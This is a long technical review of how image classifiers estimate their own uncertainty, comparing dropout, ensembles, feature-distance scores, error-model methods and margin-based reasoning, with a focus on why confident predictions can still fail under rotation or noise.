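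On CIFAR-10, Teye and colleagues measured the average log probability given to the right class. A 32-layer ResNet used in the ordinary way scored −0.32. With batch-norm sampling, a single pass scored worse, at −0.36, because one random batch only adds noise. Two passes matched the ordinary score, eight reached −0.29, and from 32 passes on the score stayed at −0.28. The improvement from −0.32 to −0.28 raises the geometric mean probability of the right class from about 0.73 to 0.76. Batches of fewer than 16 images made the results worse. The score depends on the overall quality of the probabilities, so it doesn't isolate how much better the method ranks right predictions above wrong ones.

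### Deep ensembles

The most direct way to get different versions of a network is to train several. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. The networks share an architecture and a full training set, but each starts from different random weights and trains on the images in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their class probabilities. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, is standard in other kinds of ensemble but made results worse here, probably because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

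The ensemble method can also include adversarial training, which adds to each training image a copy shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. This smooths the network's output around that image. Adversarial training helped on MNIST, but on a dataset of photographed house numbers the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. At test time, each network still receives only the unaltered input.

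Averaging the networks' predictions also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the gain came from the first five. On MNIST and the house numbers, ensembles were more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout and gave better probabilities when the number of networks equaled the number of dropout passes.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. A posterior has to depend on the training data, but engineers often choose the dropout rate without reference to the data, and that rate affects how much predictions vary between passes. They think dropout is more plausibly an ensemble whose members share weights. If they are right, the spread from dropout still measures disagreement, but its size depends partly on the chosen dropout rate.

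*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), still calls deep ensembles the gold standard. It attributes their advantage to diversity, since separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions that fit the data about equally well, whereas dropout produces variants of a single solution.

### Ambiguity and disagreement

An averaged prediction can be uncertain because every version of the network is undecided or because the versions contradict one another. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, separate the two with entropy, written $H$:

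$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The predictive entropy is the entropy of the prediction averaged over the runs. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs. It measures how much we would expect to learn about the network's weights if we were told the correct label for this input.

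If a two-class network is run four times and every run returns (0.5, 0.5), the average is also (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Each run has the same entropy, so the mutual information is 0. If two runs return (1, 0) and two return (0, 1), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each run now has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.693. An image that could be either a 1 or a 7 tends towards the first case, while an input unlike anything in the training data may produce the second.

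Mutual information can be positive even when every run predicts the same class. If two runs return (0.9, 0.1) and two return (0.6, 0.4), all four choose the first class. The predictive entropy is 0.562 and the average member entropy is 0.499, so the mutual information is 0.063.

If all four runs return (1, 0) but the second class is correct, every measure of uncertainty is zero. Networks trained on the same images can learn the same mistake, and more resampling will not reveal it.

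The choice of measure matters because many systems use only part of this information. To accept or decline predictions with Monte Carlo dropout, Rabanser averages the softmax outputs and takes the largest entry, which is the MSP of the averaged prediction. This score is 0.5 both when all four runs give each class equal probability and when two runs strongly favor one class and two the other. That may be reasonable for selective classification, since the prediction is a coin toss either way. Other systems use the variance of the softmax outputs across runs. Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, which may explain why this ad hoc score works fairly well.

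Researchers usually call average member entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise or ambiguity in the data, and mutual information epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance that more data could reduce. The calculations don't fully justify these labels. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, find several incoherencies in using the two quantities this way and question whether total uncertainty can be divided into a sum. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modeling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the kind of model and the features available to it. For example, a 32-by-32-pixel image may show only an ambiguous brown smudge where the original photograph clearly shows a frog. At either resolution, the split has no component for what would happen if someone rotated the picture.

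### Varying the weights and varying the input

Let $h_w(x)$ be the class that a network with weights $w$ predicts for input $x$. Disagreement among randomized versions concerns the probability

$$\Pr_{w' \sim q}\big[h_{w'}(x) \neq h_w(x)\big],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of weights that dropout, batch-norm sampling or repeated training produces. (For batch-norm sampling, $w$ includes the normalization statistics.) Lack of robustness to natural variation concerns the probability

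$$\Pr_{t}\big[h_w(t(x)) \neq h_w(x)\big],$$

where $t$ is a random rotation, shift or other natural change. This is one minus the expected neighbor consistency. The first probability holds $x$ fixed and the second holds $w$ fixed.

Inputs that are sensitive to changes in the weights may still usually be sensitive to changes in the input as well. The simplest argument for this uses the margin, which in a two-class linear classifier is the product $w \cdot x$. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes the margin by $\delta \cdot x$, and changing the input by $\epsilon$ changes it by $w \cdot \epsilon$. If the margin is small, either change can reverse the prediction. For deep networks, *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) treats the margin between the top two classes as an indicator of robustness to changed weights, and *Non-Singular Adversarial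 Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) bounds the margin when weights and input change together. Since inputs whose predictions are easily reversed tend to lie near class boundaries, some correlation between the two sensitivities is likely.

A second argument doesn't depend on small margins. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that noise on a layer's weights is equivalent to noise on the signal that passes through it. The same change in the signal has the same effect on later layers whether it came from the weights or the picture. If random changes to the signal easily alter a prediction, rotating the picture may well alter it too.

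However, a rotation does not change the signal at random. Suppose a network computes the margin of bird over airplane from two features, as $1 \cdot a + 3 \cdot b$. For an upright bird, $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so the margin is 2. Random changes of up to 0.2 in each weight leave it between 1.6 and 2.4, and every version of the network classifies the image as a bird. Tilting the picture lowers $a$ to 1.8 and $b$ to −0.7. The margin becomes 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3, and the network classifies the image as an airplane. The second feature has the larger weight, but it was zero in the upright picture, so neither changing its weight nor dropping its unit would have had any effect there. Randomizing the weights can't reveal a network's dependence on features that appear only when the image changes.

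Networks can also disagree about a picture even when rotating it wouldn't change any of their answers. For example, several networks might classify pictures only by average color but use different cutoffs between classes. They may disagree about a picture of a brown animal, but rotating the picture about its center barely changes its average color, so each network keeps its answer.

Mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal note, so it must be low whenever the averaged prediction is confident. With ten classes and an averaged MSP of 0.98, it is at most 0.14, compared with a theoretical maximum of 2.30. An image of a bird that scores 0.98 in a single ordinary pass can still have high mutual information if the randomized runs disagree enough to pull the average down. But if they all predict "bird" with high confidence, as in the example with two features,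 the image looks safe by every measure in this family.

A limited search found no study that measures, image by image, how well disagreement across weights tracks neighbor consistency. The nearest evidence comes from segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to input changes as complementary. According to the paper, thin structures and boundaries in scans of blood vessels tend to give high disagreement across transformed inputs even when dropout shows only moderate uncertainty, but it states this as background and doesn't test it. It also cites a comparison on brain tumors by Mehrtash and colleagues (2020), in which uncertainty from transformed inputs correlated more strongly with segmentation error than uncertainty from dropout did. That result suggests that the two scores contain different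 information, but the comparison used error on the original scan, not neighbor consistency.

### Error detection and its cost

Recent results show that these methods can detect errors on unaltered inputs, but not how far they improve on MSP. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) uses dropout to decide which brain scans to refer to a doctor. Deferring the 5% of scans with the highest entropy left an accuracy of about 98% on the rest, and the AURC was 0.010 to 0.011. A random ordering would have an AURC equal to the overall error rate, which these figures put at a minimum of about 0.019, so entropy clearly ranks errors better than chance. A confidence output that needed only one pass failed in the same setting.

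*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares an ensemble of five networks with MoDEX, a new method that needs one network and one pass. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy was 92.55% and MoDEX's was 92.46%. For error detection, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, was 99.32% for the ensemble and 99.18% for MoDEX. Correct predictions are probably the positive class, because the values are so high, and in that case a random ordering would already score about 92.5%. The ensemble's lead is small for five times as many passes, though the comparison comes from MoDEX's developers.

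The search found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that reports error-detection figures for MSP alongside dropout or ensembles on the same images. Such a comparison would need to account for differences in accuracy. On ImageNet, going from one network to five reduced the number of errors by about a seventh, so an ensemble's confidence score is tested on fewer errors, and not necessarily the same ones. A lower AURC could therefore come from better classification with no improvement in the confidence ranking.

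The costs are easier to compare:

| Method | What changes between runs | Networks to train | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | 1 | 10 for a reasonable mean; 100 in the digit test |
| Batch-norm sampling | Normalization statistics | 1 | Gains on CIFAR-10 level off at 32 |
| Deep ensemble | All the weights | 5 | 5 |

The resources each method needs depend on more than the number of forward passes. Dropout passes can run in parallel, and if dropout acts only before the last layer, as in the digit test, the earlier layers need to run only once. Batch-norm sampling needs the training images, or statistics saved from them, at test time. A five-member ensemble stores five times as many parameters as a single network. In the vessel experiments of *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, such an ensemble took roughly four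 times as long to run as a Monte Carlo dropout model.

Testing robustness directly does not require excessive computation compared with any of the sampling methods. Zhong and colleagues sampled 50 neighbors per image, which takes half as many passes through the network as Gal and Ghahramani used for each rotated digit. Entropy can also summarize disagreement among predictions for rotated copies of an image, as it does for randomized networks. Zhong and colleagues list it among the measures to try in future work, along with the variation ratio, which is the share of runs that differ from the most common prediction.

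## What do internal features and auxiliary models add?

A network's features are the last set of intermediate values it computes before its logits, usually several hundred numbers per image. Images that the network treats alike tend to have similar features. MSP, dropout and ensembles use only the final outputs, while other estimators compare an image's features with those of training images or fit a second model to the network's mistakes. Most of these other estimators need only one pass through the network on the unaltered input.

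### Distances to training examples

Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, checks a prediction against the classes of nearby training examples. It first drops a chosen fraction of each class's examples, those in the most thinly populated regions, because they may be outliers. If $H_c$ is what remains of class $c$ and the network predicts $\hat y$, the score is

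$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat y}\, d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{\hat y})},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest remaining example. Suppose the nearest bird is at distance 2, the nearest cat at 5 and the nearest airplane at 6. If the network predicts "bird", the Trust Score is 5/2 = 2.5. If it predicts "airplane" for the same photograph, the score is 2/6 = 0.33. The score has no upper limit, so it can rank predictions but isn't a probability. One can measure the distances between raw inputs or between the values in any layer of the network.

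Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high Trust Score means the network probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given the input. The score therefore helps identify unreasonable predictions, but a reasonable prediction isn't always likely to be right. If smudges of a certain kind are frogs 60% of the time and cats 40% of the time, the best classifier predicts "frog" and is wrong on 40% of them. Under the theorem, "frog" could still have a high Trust Score.

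On five small benchmark datasets, Trust Score ranked predictions better than the classifier's own confidence, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or a logistic regression. The advantage shrank as a network became more accurate. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographed house numbers, Trust Score gave little or no improvement, and the result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative. Changing the network layer used to compute Trust Score's distances made little difference.

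Many other scores are of this type. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017) estimates how densely training examples fill the region around an input's features, and reports better results when the network is adversarially trained. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines the network's class probabilities with the input's similarity to its nearest training examples in every class. "Neighborhood" in this literature means other photographs in the training set, whereas Zhong and colleagues use "neighbors" for altered versions of the same photograph. A photograph of a bird can be close to many correctly labeled birds in the training set, and the network can still classify it as an airplane when it is tilted.

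### Models of the network's errors

RIO appears in the list of confidence measures that Zhong and colleagues criticize, but it is a method for regression, in which a network outputs a number instead of a class. Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*, leave the trained network alone and fit a second model to its residuals, $r_i = y_i - \hat y_i$, the differences between true values and predictions. The second model is a Gaussian process. It predicts the residual for a new case from the residuals of similar cases, and its variance grows when similar cases are scarce. It measures similarity with a sum of two terms:

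$$k = \sigma_{\text{in}}^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell_{\text{in}}^2}\right) + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat y - \hat y')^2}{2\ell_{\text{out}}^2}\right)$$

The first term is large when two inputs are alike, and the second when the network's outputs for them are alike.

Suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs, and RIO has seen only one face, whose age the network underestimated by 4 years. Both $\sigma^2$ values are 10, and the noise variance is 4. If the two exponentials for a new face are 0.3 and 0.9, then $k = 3 + 9 = 12$. The known face has a similarity of 20 to itself, so the predicted residual for the new face is $\frac{12}{20+4} \times 4 = 2$ years, with a variance of $20 - \frac{12^2}{24} = 14$. If the network estimates the new face's age as 30, RIO changes the estimate to 32, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 years. A face that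 resembles the known one in neither respect gets no correction and a standard deviation of about 4.5 years.

Qiu and colleagues applied RIO to an age-estimation network and about 172,000 photographs. RIO reduced the average error from 7.43 to 6.35 years, and the 95% intervals contained the true age 94% of the time. It also reduced the network's error on all 12 of their other datasets. Combining input and output similarity generally worked better than using either alone.

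Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) adapted the method to classifiers in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* and called the result RED. It assigns each training prediction a target of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the Gaussian process learns the difference between this target and MSP. At an MSP of 0.9, the residual is +0.1 for a correct prediction and −0.9 for a wrong one. RED adds the predicted residual to the MSP of a new input, so the score falls if the input resembles ones that were misclassified with high confidence. It also reports a variance, which shows when few similar examples support the score. RED does not change the classifier's predictions. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested it on 125 small datasets and two vision tasks and report that it detects errors effectively.

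ConfidNet (Corbière et al., 2019) trains a second neural network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, since the true class is unknown when the system is in use. If the classifier gives a picture of a bird a probability of 0.84 for airplane and 0.11 for bird, MSP is 0.84 but the true-class probability is 0.11. The two are equal when the prediction is right. With $K$ classes, the prediction must be right if the true-class probability is above 0.5 and wrong if it is below $1/K$. Qiu and Miikkulainen object that ConfidNet is itself an ordinary network, so it may return an arbitrary score for an unfamiliar input without indicating that the score is unreliable.

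RED and ConfidNet both learn from the network's performance on unmodified inputs. RED also has no built-in way to link a photograph to its rotated copy. Rotation changes so many pixels that the Gaussian process's input kernel may assign the two images a low similarity.

### Attribution-based confidence

Attribution-based confidence comes closer to measuring robustness. Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, trust a prediction if it holds for inputs near the one given. An image has too many pixels to sample its surroundings thoroughly, so they concentrate on the pixels that contribute most to the prediction:

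1. Compute each pixel's attribution $A_j$, its contribution to the predicted class's logit relative to a baseline such as an all-black image.
2. Give each pixel a selection probability proportional to $|A_j / x_j|$, where $x_j$ is its value. This ratio approximates how sensitive the logit is to the pixel.
3. Make altered copies of the image by resetting selected pixels to their baseline values.
4. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original prediction.

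A toy classifier with three inputs predicts "bird" when $3x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 2$ is positive. If all three inputs are 1, the total is 2.5. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 3, 1 and 0.5, so the inputs are selected for resetting with probabilities 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. Resetting $x_1$ makes the total −0.5 and changes the prediction, but resetting either of the others does not. If each copy has one input reset, about 0.33 of the copies are expected to keep the prediction, and this share is the confidence. Selecting the inputs with equal probability would give 0.67. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the score as a conservative estimate of what equal probabilities would give, provided that the attributions are accurate.

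Like neighbor consistency, attribution-based confidence estimates the probability that a prediction survives a random change $t$ to the input, but its $t$ blanks out influential pixels instead of rotating the image or adding fog. The objection by Zhong and colleagues is still literally correct, because it concerns natural robustness. However, at least one existing confidence estimator does check whether a prediction holds for nearby inputs. Using rotations in step 3 would turn attribution-based confidence into the kind of test that they found missing.

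But the choice of $t$ matters a lot. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so resetting pixels to black can only erase parts of a stroke, whereas rotating the digit also turns some black pixels white. A network could therefore keep its prediction for every blanked copy and lose it after a small rotation. Conversely, a network that recognizes a bird mainly by its beak may change its prediction when the beak is blanked out but keep it when the photograph is tilted, because the beak is still there.

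Jha and colleagues used rotation only to produce test images. They rotated digits by up to 50 degrees and computed a confidence score for each rotated digit by blanking out some of its pixels. Accuracy and confidence both fell as the angle grew. Like the dropout test on rotated digits, this experiment does not show whether the score of an upright digit predicts errors when that digit is rotated.

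The score was also lower for images outside the training classes. With a digit classifier, 70% of MNIST digits scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing images.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019) liked the idea of testing how easily a prediction changes, but doubted that the method beat Platt scaling, which calibrates the logits on held-out labeled data. The reviewer also criticized the all-black baseline, because black pixels match it and so can't receive any attribution. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, designers of safety-critical systems would probably also need a separate monitor for the environment.

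### What MSP leaves out

Trust Score's poor results on images raise the question of whether features contain anything about errors that MSP doesn't already capture. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, approach it through the classifier head, the final layer that turns features $\phi$ into logits by $z = W\phi + b$. By the chain rule, the gradient of MSP with respect to the features is

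$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathrm{MSP} = W^{\top} \nabla_z\,\mathrm{MSP}.$$

For any given image, the gradient of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with respect to the features is a single direction in feature space. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so 767 independent directions are at right angles to the gradient, and a small step in any of them leaves MSP unchanged to first order. For example, if a two-class network's logits depend only on the first of two features, images with features (2, 0) and (2, 5) have the same MSP, even if no training image had a second feature above 1.

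The result holds only near a given image, because the gradient's direction differs from image to image and a large step in any direction can change MSP. It also doesn't explain why confident predictions fail under rotation, because a small step that leaves MSP at 0.98 also leaves the predicted class unchanged. Shin and Kim conclude only that a useful addition to MSP must vary in directions in which MSP stays constant. Experiments are needed to determine which of those directions matter for detecting errors.

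One study varied how a detector projects the features, how it measures distance, and whether it compares an image with all training images or only with those of the predicted class. When the detector was used alone on ViT-B/16, restricting the comparison to the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When the detector was combined with maximum softmax probability (MSP), the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. The study's explanation is that training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the head uses. Ordinary feature distances then mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to its predicted class, which MSP already reflects.

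The remaining signal is whether an image looks atypical of its predicted class in ways that have little to do with telling classes apart. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, measures it without retraining the network:

1. Take the features of the correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove these from every image's features. In ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 dimensions, called the residual.
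2. For a new image, find the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the image's MSP into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, relative to correctly classified validation images. Higher values mean that the image is more typical or more confident.
4. Combine them as $w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ chosen on clean validation images to maximize AUROC.

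With $w = 0.8$, an image at the 50th percentile on both measures scores −0.69. If its residual is at the 2nd percentile, the score drops to −1.34. Lowering the MSP percentile from 50 to about 22 instead would have the same effect.

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers under 77 conditions each, giving 385 comparisons. Seventy-five of the conditions were artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather, at different severities. The other two were ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in other renditions. Their main measure was excess AURC, the gap between a score's AURC and that of a perfect ranking. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 comparisons. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and its worst loss was 0.0002.

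Most of the gains are small, however. These are average AUROCs over the 77 conditions for three of the classifiers:

| Network | MSP | Trust Score | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8073 | 0.8406 |

The count of 382 is therefore better evidence that adding the residual to MSP is safe than that it helps much. The 385 conditions are also not independent, because the corruptions reuse the same photographs. Some gains were larger, such as the rise in AUROC from 0.820 to 0.839 for the transformer Swin-B on ImageNet-R. CANARY generally helped most where MSP was worst at ranking errors on clean images. Two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning fit this pattern. The average gain was 0.08 points for the version with the better MSP and 0.42 points for the other.

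Trust Score matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 130 of the 385 conditions, but on AUROC in only 17. At worst, its AUROC was 0.13 below MSP's. On weather corruptions with Swin-B, however, its AUROC averaged 0.831, compared with 0.826 for CANARY and 0.820 for MSP. CANARY evidently doesn't capture everything useful in the features, but Trust Score alone is too erratic to replace MSP.

### When adding distance hurts

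*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a simpler feature distance on one ResNet-18 with 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gogulapati rescaled the features and measured each image's distance to the average of correctly classified examples of its predicted class. Wrong predictions lay farther from this average than right ones, but the distance ranked errors much worse than MSP, with an AUROC of 0.822 against 0.923.

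Combining MSP and entropy by logistic regression gave an AUROC of 0.924, almost the same as MSP alone. Adding distance lowered it to 0.881. Performance fell most among the most trusted predictions. The top 5,000 of the 10,000 test images included 8 errors when ranked by MSP and 34 when ranked by the three-part score.

This also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati looked for thresholds at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions was at most 5%. With 250 labeled images to compute the bound, MSP had such a threshold and accepted 71% of the test images, but the three-part score had none. With 1,000 labeled images, both could meet the target, but the three-part score accepted fewer test images than MSP (81% versus 85%).

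A useless signal can always be given zero weight in a combined score, so the loss must come partly from how the signals were combined. Logistic regression is fitted to give accurate error probabilities, not the best ranking. The MSP values were also bunched close to 1, so adding even a moderate distance term can reorder the confident predictions. Gogulapati proposes this explanation but didn't test it. CANARY converts the MSP values to percentiles, which spreads them out, and sets its weight by AUROC.

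Redundancy with MSP is at best part of the explanation. The rank correlation between distance and MSP was only about 0.39, so much of the variation in distance was not shared with MSP, though it may have been noise. A distance based on residuals might not have helped much either, since Shin and Kim found that the residual alone had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.57 for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-100.

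Gogulapati's result comes from a single training run on clean images. ShiftGuard has not been tested under distribution shift. A full Trust Score might also have done better than a distance to class averages.

### Neighbors that the network never processes

An image's features and the weights of the classifier head determine how far, and in which direction, the features must move to change the predicted class, but not how far a 20-degree tilt will move them. Suppose two upright photographs of birds have identical features, 0.5 units from the boundary with "airplane". MSP and any distance computed from those features are then the same for both photographs. If tilting moves the first photograph's features 0.1 units toward the boundary and the second's 0.8 units, only the second will be classified as "airplane".

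Exact coincidences like this are rare, and images with similar features may often respond to rotation in similar ways. Features can therefore help predict robustness if someone has already tested the network on altered copies of other images. Zhong and colleagues used such tests to train a detector that predicts weak points from features. Trust Score and CANARY compare features with those of unaltered training images, so any information they provide about rotation is incidental.

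Even scoring the tilted photograph itself may not reveal the failure. CANARY can lower its confidence if the photograph's features look unlike those of ordinary airplanes. But Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method can't detect a confident error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. A tilted bird whose features match those of ordinary airplanes would have a high MSP and a high CANARY score.

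## Why can two equally confident predictions differ in robustness?

A network's prediction changes when its margin, the gap between the top two logits, falls to zero. Whether noise or a tilt changes the prediction depends on how large the margin is and how quickly it shrinks as the picture changes. With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the size of the margin, so two equally confident predictions can differ in robustness if their margins shrink at different rates.

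### Margin and sensitivity

Let $g(x)$ be the margin of a two-class classifier for input $x$. The softmax probability of the predicted class is $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, so a margin of 4 always gives a confidence of 0.982.

Suppose the margin is a linear function of the pixel values, $g(x) = u \cdot x + b$. The vector $u$ is the gradient of the margin, and each entry gives the change in the margin per unit change in one pixel. Its length $\|u\|$, the gradient norm, measures how sensitive the margin is to the image. Now add independent Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel:

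$$g(x + \epsilon) = g(x) + u \cdot \epsilon$$

The last term is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma\|u\|$. The prediction survives if the total stays positive, which has probability

$$\text{robustness} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sigma \|u\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This is the expected neighbor consistency when the neighbors are noisy copies. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, credit the formula to earlier work and extend it to more classes.

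Two images with a margin of 4 both have a confidence of 0.982, but their robustness to noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ also depends on the gradient norm. If the gradient norm is 1 for the first image, the ratio is 4/0.5 = 8, and its robustness is almost exactly 1. If the gradient norm is 10 for the second, the ratio is 4/5 = 0.8, and its robustness is 0.788, so about one noisy copy in five gets a different label. A less confident prediction can be more robust than the second image's. With a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, the confidence is 0.731 but the robustness is 0.977.

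Two equally confident predictions from the same linear two-class classifier can't differ in robustness, because the classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. Within that classifier, a larger margin always means greater robustness. In a deep network, the gradient varies from input to input, so predictions with equal margins can differ in sensitivity.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a large margin does not limit sensitivity. They set one logit to $A - n\,(x - x_0)\cdot v$, where $v$ is a unit vector, and fix the other at zero. At $x_0$ the margin is $A$, and it falls by $n$ for every unit of movement along $v$. Both $A$ and $n$ can be any positive numbers, so the prediction can be arbitrarily confident and the margin arbitrarily steep. With $A = 20$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the confidence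 differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, but a movement of 0.02 along $v$ reaches the decision boundary.

A steep margin doesn't by itself make a prediction fragile. When $A$ and $n$ are both 1,000, for example, the boundary is still one unit away. Every classifier in the theorem's proof is linear, so within each one the margin still ranks inputs correctly. The proof establishes that a confidence score can fail to reveal a steep margin, but not that this happens in trained networks.

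### Distance to the boundary

Dividing the margin by the gradient norm gives the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For the two images above, the distances are 4 and 0.4. In a deep network, this ratio is only a first-order approximation of the distance, an approximation that *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) attributes to Elsayed and colleagues.

An attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary needs to cover only this distance. Random noise mostly moves the image in directions that have little effect on the margin. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights tolerate random noise whose length scales as $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance, where $d$ is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about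 55.

Distance also seems to contain information about errors that MSP misses. *RAT* (2025) detects misclassified images with the robust radius, the smallest change to an image that alters its prediction. When *RAT* tested only predictions with high softmax probability, every score it compared became worse at finding errors, but the robust radius lost less than the others. However, the test measured whether the current predictions were right, not whether they would survive a natural variation.

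Even the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary does not fully determine how robust the prediction is to random changes, because boundaries curve. A boundary may bend away from one image but wrap around another at the same distance. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) illustrates this with two points at the same distance from a curved boundary, one less robust than the other. It also shows a point that lies much closer to the boundary than another but is equally robust.

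### Rotating a photograph

The same reasoning applies to a natural variation, as an invented example shows. Two upright photographs of birds both have a margin of 4, and so a confidence of 0.982. Rotate each by a random angle $\theta$, uniform between −30 and 30 degrees, and suppose that the margin changes linearly with the angle:

$$g(\theta) = 4 - s\,\theta$$

For the first photograph, $s$ is 0.1 per degree. Its margin falls from 7 at −30 degrees to 1 at 30 degrees, so no neighbor gets a different label. For the second, $s$ is 0.4 per degree, and the margin reaches zero at 10 degrees. The label changes for every angle between 10 and 30 degrees, which is 20 of the 60 degrees and so one third of the neighbors. If "bird" is correct and we sample 50 neighbors, the expected neighbor accuracy is about 0.67, which makes the second photograph a weak point at a cutoff of 0.75. At 20 degrees its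 margin is −4, so the network assigns the wrong class the same 0.982 confidence it assigned the right class at 0 degrees.

The slope $s$ isn't the gradient norm. By the chain rule, near the upright position,

$$\frac{dg}{d\theta} = \nabla g(x) \cdot \frac{dx}{d\theta},$$

where $dx/d\theta$ is the change in the pixels per degree of rotation. If the gradient norm is 10 and one degree changes the pixels by a vector of length 0.5, the margin can change by anything from −5 to 5 per degree, depending on the angle between the two vectors. If they are perpendicular, a small rotation leaves the margin unchanged, however large the gradient norm. A photograph can therefore be sensitive to noise and insensitive to rotation, or sensitive to fog and insensitive to both.

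Han and colleagues extend their result to Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. In the two-class case, the denominator $\sigma\|u\|$ becomes $\sqrt{u^{\top} C u}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is always perpendicular to the gradient, the denominator is zero and the noise never changes a linear classifier's prediction.

A real network's margin may not change linearly over a rotation as large as 30 degrees. It might fall below zero at 10 degrees and rise above it again at 20. The linear example shows why equal confidence doesn't guarantee equal robustness, but measuring robustness still requires running the network on the rotated copies.

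### Why temperature scaling leaves robustness unchanged

Temperature scaling never changes a prediction, so it can't change robustness either. In the formula for a linear classifier, dividing every logit by $T$ divides both the margin and the gradient norm by $T$, and the two factors cancel:

$$\frac{g(x)/T}{\sigma\,\|u\|/T} = \frac{g(x)}{\sigma\|u\|}$$

At $T = 2$, a margin of 4 becomes 2, and the confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.881. At $T = 0.5$, the confidence instead rises to 0.9997. At either value of $T$, the robustness of the two images in the noise example is unchanged, near 1 for one and 0.788 for the other. In the rotation example with $T = 2$, the second photograph's margin starts at 2 and falls by 0.2 per degree, so its label still changes at 10 degrees.

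Temperature scaling also leaves decision boundaries in place when margins are nonlinear. A confidence of 0.98 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of robustness, since temperature scaling could give the same prediction almost any other confidence. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) reports a similar effect in trained ImageNet classifiers, where rescaling the features could improve calibration but left accuracy unchanged.

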